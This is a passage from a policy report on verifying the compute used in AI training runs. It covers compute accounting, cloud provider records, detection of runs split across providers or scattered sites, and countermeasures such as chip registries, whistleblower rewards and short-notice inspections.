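| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | The most complete versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical measurements, with re-runs of declared work | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
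| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The layers partly protect one another. Defeating a chip's security features might take several engineers, for example, any of whom could report it.

A system of checks is about as strong as its weakest task. If it had a 99% chance of finding undeclared work on known chips but only a 50% chance of finding hidden chips, a rational violator would use hidden chips. Likewise, better fingerprints on monitored chips are of little use if a run can move to chips that nobody monitors.

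### Compute accounting

Compute accounting checks whether the declared work explains all the time that the known chips were active. In one version by Baker and colleagues, the verifier calculates:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The earlier example run performs 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. A chip's peak is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run explains:

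10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

If the chips run continuously for 96 days, the training run accounts for all their time. With a four-hour stop every day, the run takes 116 days, which contain about 83 million chip-hours. About 14 million of those fall during the stops, enough for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. An operator who pauses training this way would therefore have to prove that the chips were idle during the stops.

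An electricity meter on each server could provide that proof. The proof is most convincing if the operator switches the chips off, because an energy reading alone cannot rule out hidden work on a chip that is supposedly idle.

Utilisation is another source of uncertainty. The verifier has to assume high utilisation, because an operator that exceeded the assumed figure would have spare chip-hours. If the verifier assumed 50% utilisation for the example run, the declared work would account for only 80% of the time the run took.

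Frequent restarts make this problem worse because they lower average utilisation. For the Beam model, a verifier who assumed steady-state utilisation could not account for about 14% of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, but a flexible site might also need an allowance for restarts that it can document.

#### How duplicated work counts

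To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and compute them again when calculating how to change the weights. Baker and colleagues distinguish the unique operations a model requires from the hardware operations the chips perform. Prediction calculations make up a third of the unique operations, so a run that repeats all of them performs a third more hardware operations than unique ones.

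The formula above counts only unique operations. Another version estimates the hardware total from power and other measurements, then compares it with the declared unique total. If the verifier allowed for no repetition, a quarter of the hardware operations in this example would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit how many hardware operations an operator may use for each unique one.

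A declaration could also list the same job more than once to account for extra chip-hours, so the verifier would look for near-copies among the declared jobs and require them to be rare. But a flexible run might produce legitimate near-copies, because it repeats the steps it lost in a failure. Failure logs would help the verifier distinguish these from false entries. The chip-hours spent on the lost work have to appear in the accounts even if the law does not count that work towards the model's total.

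### Older chips, tampering and abuse

Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote in 2023, and many lacked the security features the scheme needs. Those chips limit how small a run the scheme can reliably detect. At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's AI compute was equivalent to about 157,000 H100s. If they could all work together at 40% utilisation, they could do the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about 100 days. Low-communication training makes it easier to combine scattered chips, so even a small unmonitored share is a serious weakness.

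Shavit expects older chips to matter less as new ones become faster. Replacing them sooner would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues. A cheaper approach would be to attach monitoring devices to existing chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines such a system, with network taps and secure facilities for re-running samples of the work. The design goals are for it to cost less than 10% as much as the AI hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes.

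#### Tampering

Shavit accepts that an operator's unlimited physical access to its own chips may be enough to defeat their security features. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD.

The usual reply is that tampering only has to be detectable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this standard because nuclear inspections already use it. Most physical attacks would damage the chip in ways an inspector could find. Cankaya adds that an operator trying to cheat in secret has to get past every random check, because being caught once is enough to expose it. But Cankaya does not expect seals or other anti-tamper technology to be enough against a powerful state, so the system also relies on cameras and possibly guards.

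#### Secrecy

Developers will not want outsiders to have access to their weights, data or code. Hashes and isolated clusters are meant to prevent this. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used a version of this idea in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running confidential safety tests on hardware that can run an agreed program on private data without exposing it. Such tests are much easier than checking a whole training run when the operator is hostile.

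Encrypting traffic for security can also hinder verification, because a tap inside a cluster cannot decrypt the traffic unless the operator shares the key. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing keys only with chips that the operator can supervise.

#### Abuse of power

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use chip monitoring for surveillance. A government could also use a licensing system to shut down a rival's computers. One safeguard is to exempt small users, as Shavit's scheme does by excluding consumer graphics cards. To limit the misuse of licences, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the operator could issue its own licences while the verifier watched, so the verifier would learn which chips were in use but could not switch them off.

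Even a verifier acting in good faith could mistake a fault for cheating. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical error as a violation, but cheating would be easy to excuse if every anomaly were put down to error. The two sides would therefore have to test the system for common false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them. Flexible sites would probably produce more false alarms than steady ones, because restarts, lost steps and unresponsive chips are normal at them.

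## Can records from many providers and sites be added up into one run?

A verifier could add up the segments of a run from several cloud providers' records if the providers knew who their customers were and shared what they knew. Providers already collect most of the necessary data, but each holds only its own. Cloud providers' records also leave out chips that a developer owns and operates itself. To find those chips, a verifier would need other tools, such as chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

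### What providers already record

Cloud providers keep detailed records to bill customers and maintain their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
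| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content of the work | Code, data, settings | No | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most useful for measuring compute, because they contain everything in the usual formula except utilisation, which the provider has to assume. The resulting estimate covers everything the customer did on those chips, so if the assumed utilisation is high enough, no single training run can have used more compute on them.

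The compute estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Over the typical range of 20% to 60%, 75 million hours on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could amount to anywhere from 5.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Providers that measure how busy the chips are can narrow this range.

Heim and colleagues want the law to require providers to identify customers who use compute on the scale of frontier training, check what those customers declare and report to the authorities. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering. The same requirements would apply to a company that trains models in its own data centres. But that company would be writing the records about itself, so they would be little more independent than its own declaration.

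Governments have made little progress towards such a system. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 would have made US providers report large training runs by foreign customers.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. The government could still attach conditions when it licenses chip sales to foreign providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that those providers could report large customers' total compute twice a year.

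### Adding up the pieces

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to use providers' records to detect compute structuring (dividing a run to avoid a reporting duty). An honest flexible run is also split into many pieces, so it would go through the same checks.

The method starts by sorting workloads. Any workload the customer declares as training counts as training. For the rest, the provider checks total compute, speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines against set limits. A workload above all three limits counts as training, and one above only one or two counts as potential training. The provider ignores workloads below all three. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a compute limit of 10²⁴, so that even a piece one-hundredth the size of the whole run would count.

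The method then adds together each customer's workloads that follow one another, as well as those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the total compute reaches the legal threshold or the average speed reaches a separate limit.

Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. No provider has that many free for the whole run, so the developer uses three providers in turn, pausing for ten days after the first and five days after the second.

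| Provider | Days of training | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 35 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 30 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.09 × 10²⁶ |

Each provider's own records show less than half of California's threshold, but the combined total passes it during the third segment. The pauses don't affect the total because it counts only the work done. The method adds up everything the customer ran, so nobody has to look inside the model or prove that the segments belong to the same run.

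The speed limit would flag this customer much sooner. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier run below the limit would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that gives:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

The example run performs 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about 11 times the limit, so provider A could flag it on the first day. Even with the 15 days of pauses included, it averages 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

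### What the method depends on

Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not run an experiment or try it on real providers' records. Their argument rests on several assumptions about the cloud industry.

#### Few providers

The paper assumes that fewer than ten providers can carry out frontier training, but whether this is true depends on the threshold. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips like those in the example, while 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900, which many more companies have. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest had AI compute equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s.

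Some companies already rent large numbers of chips outside the best-known American clouds. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. China's Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwells. Tan considers 2,300 chips far too few to train a new frontier model. However, if each has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, they could reach the EU's threshold in about eight weeks.

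#### Known customers

The method adds up workloads by customer, so it works only if providers can recognise one customer behind several accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises verifiers to assume that a single actor may be coordinating customers who appear separate. A verifier that took this literally would have to add every customer's compute together, and the total would mean very little.

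Better identity checks are the obvious answer. Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters use company filings and sanctions lists to trace who really owns a high-risk customer. They rate such checks as only moderately effective, because a sophisticated actor could still get past them. Tan points out that anonymous shell companies can hide a customer's true owner. Identity checks do have the advantage of not depending on a compute threshold, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which takes this point from a game-theoretic analysis by the research organisation RAND.

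#### Shared reports

In the example, each provider needed the other two providers' figures to see the total. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) called for providers to work together for this reason. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. Avellar and Grunewald point to banks, which share signs of suspicious activity to detect fraud across institutions.

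Sharing records is fairly easy technically but hard politically. If the three segments were in the United States, Japan and Indonesia, the providers would need permission to report across borders, or a common body to report to. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would bring remote use of chips under US export rules and could make providers verify their customers. Tan sets out several objections: other countries may resent American rules for data centres on their soil, the cost of compliance could push providers towards Chinese chips, and the United States might lose some of the intelligence it can gather on Chinese AI developers while they use American clouds.

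### Runs spread over many small sites

Seferis and Fist expect that when pieces of a run train at the same time, the data they exchange will reveal them. A conventional run exchanges almost nothing with the outside world during training, so regular transfers would stand out. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this detection method would fail if the pieces could train almost independently.

That failure has become somewhat more plausible. The cited experiments used models with up to a billion parameters and cut communication about 500-fold, while the much larger Covenant-72B run cut it more than 4,000-fold. But Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of California's compute threshold, so it is weak evidence about frontier runs.

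Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful than Seferis and Fist. They think traffic volumes and destinations might reveal a run that several providers host at once, but that detecting it would be difficult unless the providers shared information. They also think an operator could probably obscure the traffic pattern. In 2025, they judged that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to deal with the risk, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to attempt such a run.

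In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using scattered hardware that no existing or proposed rule would require it to register. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters to models 10 to 300 times as large. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the figures for the largest runs very uncertain. The extra cost of training on scattered hardware makes it unattractive unless regulation gives developers a strong reason to avoid conventional training.

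Seferis and Fist could be right about rented chips, and Rahman about privately owned ones. A few large providers keep good records of the chips they rent out, but those records don't help if a developer buys its own chips without telling anyone, because the verifier then has to find them.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures, assuming that governments put them into practice. The ratings are judgements and not test results.

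| Measure | Strength against companies and other non-state actors | Strength against states | Burden on everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
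| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four measures in the table. Limits on internet speed would affect every household and business, and traffic monitoring would achieve very little because most traffic is encrypted.

#### Chip registries

A registry records who owns each chip, every transfer and when the chip is retired. It is especially useful against scattered training, which is less efficient than training in one place and so needs more chips for the same result. To avoid a complete registry, a developer would have to smuggle chips on a large scale or make its own, either of which is more plausible for a state than for a company.

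The registry depends on an accurate first count. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of Rahman's research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that countries in its proposed treaty would locate and start tracking most existing chips as soon as the agreement began.

Location checks could then confirm that registered chips were where their owners said. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the servers that send the test messages would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. NVIDIA is developing a version that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

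Many older chips cannot support these checks, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest a simpler test for them. An official picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an embassy or another approved place for examination. If 5% of a country's registered chips had gone missing, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Losing a chip for a few days would be a nuisance, but a run that can replace failed hardware should easily continue without it.

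#### Registration by memory

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed sets its 16-H100 limit by computing speed alone. Rahman recommends also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. A site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and some chips have much more memory relative to their speed than others.

MIRI has adopted the change in its draft treaty. It says the memory rule would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper also gives a fivefold increase in sites, but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. On either estimate, the rule would make a secret run more expensive and easier to notice, but would not prevent it.

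The burden on small users may be heavier than Rahman suggests. Rahman says standard workstations and servers fall well below the memory limit, but newer hardware can exceed it. By the paper's own figures, eight NVIDIA GB200 chips have 1,536 GB of memory and a combined peak speed of 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which puts them over both limits. As chips improve, governments would have to raise the limits or register many more small clusters.

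#### Whistleblower rewards

A run spread over many sites needs more people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report the run. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 18% with 20 people and over 99% with 500. Real employees influence one another, and some may not understand what they are working on, so these figures only illustrate why the number of people matters.

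Rewards could make each person more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply this model to illegal chip exports and, according to Rahman, has passed the Senate. Rahman wants a similar scheme for unauthorised training. Such schemes are much less effective against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach people working for another government.

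#### Short-notice inspections

The United States and Russia had the right to inspect each other's nuclear facilities at short notice, and Rahman reports 18 such inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. Inspecting one site in a training run spread across several sites could produce evidence that leads to the rest. Because some runs can continue after losing a site, Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

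Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, while Rahman rates them as only moderately effective, probably because the inspectors' tasks differ. Avellar and Grunewald's inspectors visit a known address and check that the listed chips are there, whereas Rahman's inspectors first have to find the right building.

Even an inspection at a known address can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme that used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, in addition to reading its serial numbers. At a site that has cut its power use to help the grid, inspectors would need the right to have some of the chips switched on for this test.

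#### Financial intelligence

The hardware for a large secret run would cost millions or even billions of dollars, and buildings and staff would add to that. Rahman argues that private companies in market economies could not easily hide such large purchases. Investigators could audit suspected buyers, much as they look for bank customers who split up payments to avoid reports. Rahman does not rate this measure separately, but it should work better against companies than against states, which can pay from secret budgets.

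### Would normal flexible use cause false alarms?

Pauses and preemptions would not by themselves trigger Seferis and Fist's method, because it counts computation, not interruptions. False alarms are more likely to come from adding up unrelated jobs. A company that keeps 3,000 preemptible chips busy with small experiments would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, just above the speed limit. Over a year, it would perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold, without training a large model.

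Serving would cause the same problem, because a large serving job can exceed at least one of the limits and count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and argue that few companies can afford frontier training anyway. But about 2,600 chips like those in the example are enough to exceed the speed limit. The world's stock at the end of 2025, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, could have supplied about 6,000 customers of that size. The real number must be much lower, since a few companies hold most of the chips, but it is probably far more than a handful.

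Better workload classification would help. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. If a provider checked 1,000 workloads, only ten of which were reportable training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms. Providers should therefore ask questions about a flagged workload before reporting it.

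#### What an honest developer could declare

Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare the purpose of large workloads, so that providers can compare the declarations with their own measurements. A developer with a flexible run could also answer the likely questions in advance. The proposals do not describe a declaration for flexible runs, but such a declaration could include the following.

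| What the developer declares | What it explains | Who could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One identifier for the whole run | Which jobs at different providers belong together | Each provider |
| Planned compute and running total | How close the run is to a threshold | Providers, from chip-hours and utilisation |
| Dates, location and chips for each segment | Gaps, moves and changes of hardware | Providers, from billing records |
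| Reason for each stop | Whether it was a preemption, a failure or a grid request | The provider or grid operator |
| Hash of the checkpoint before and after each stop | That one segment continues another | The verifier |
| Other sites taking part | Regular traffic between clusters | The providers at both ends |
| Lost and repeated work | Why chip-hours exceed the work in the final model | The verifier, from failure logs |

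Preemptions should be the easiest stops to explain, because the provider takes the chips back and can log the time. A developer that reported each preempted job as a new run would make its records look like compute structuring, even if it didn't intend any. Using one identifier for the whole run would avoid this.

Lost and repeated work needs its own entry because experts disagree about whether it should count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding recomputed work and abandoned branches would let developers leave out a substantial amount of compute. The EU's guidelines are unclear on lost steps, so a developer could report its total both with and without them. The regulator could then apply either rule without asking for the logs again.

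Providers could also warn developers before they reach a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and send warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. In the three-provider example, a warning at half of California's threshold would come about eight days into the second segment, but only if provider B knew how much compute the run had already used at provider A.
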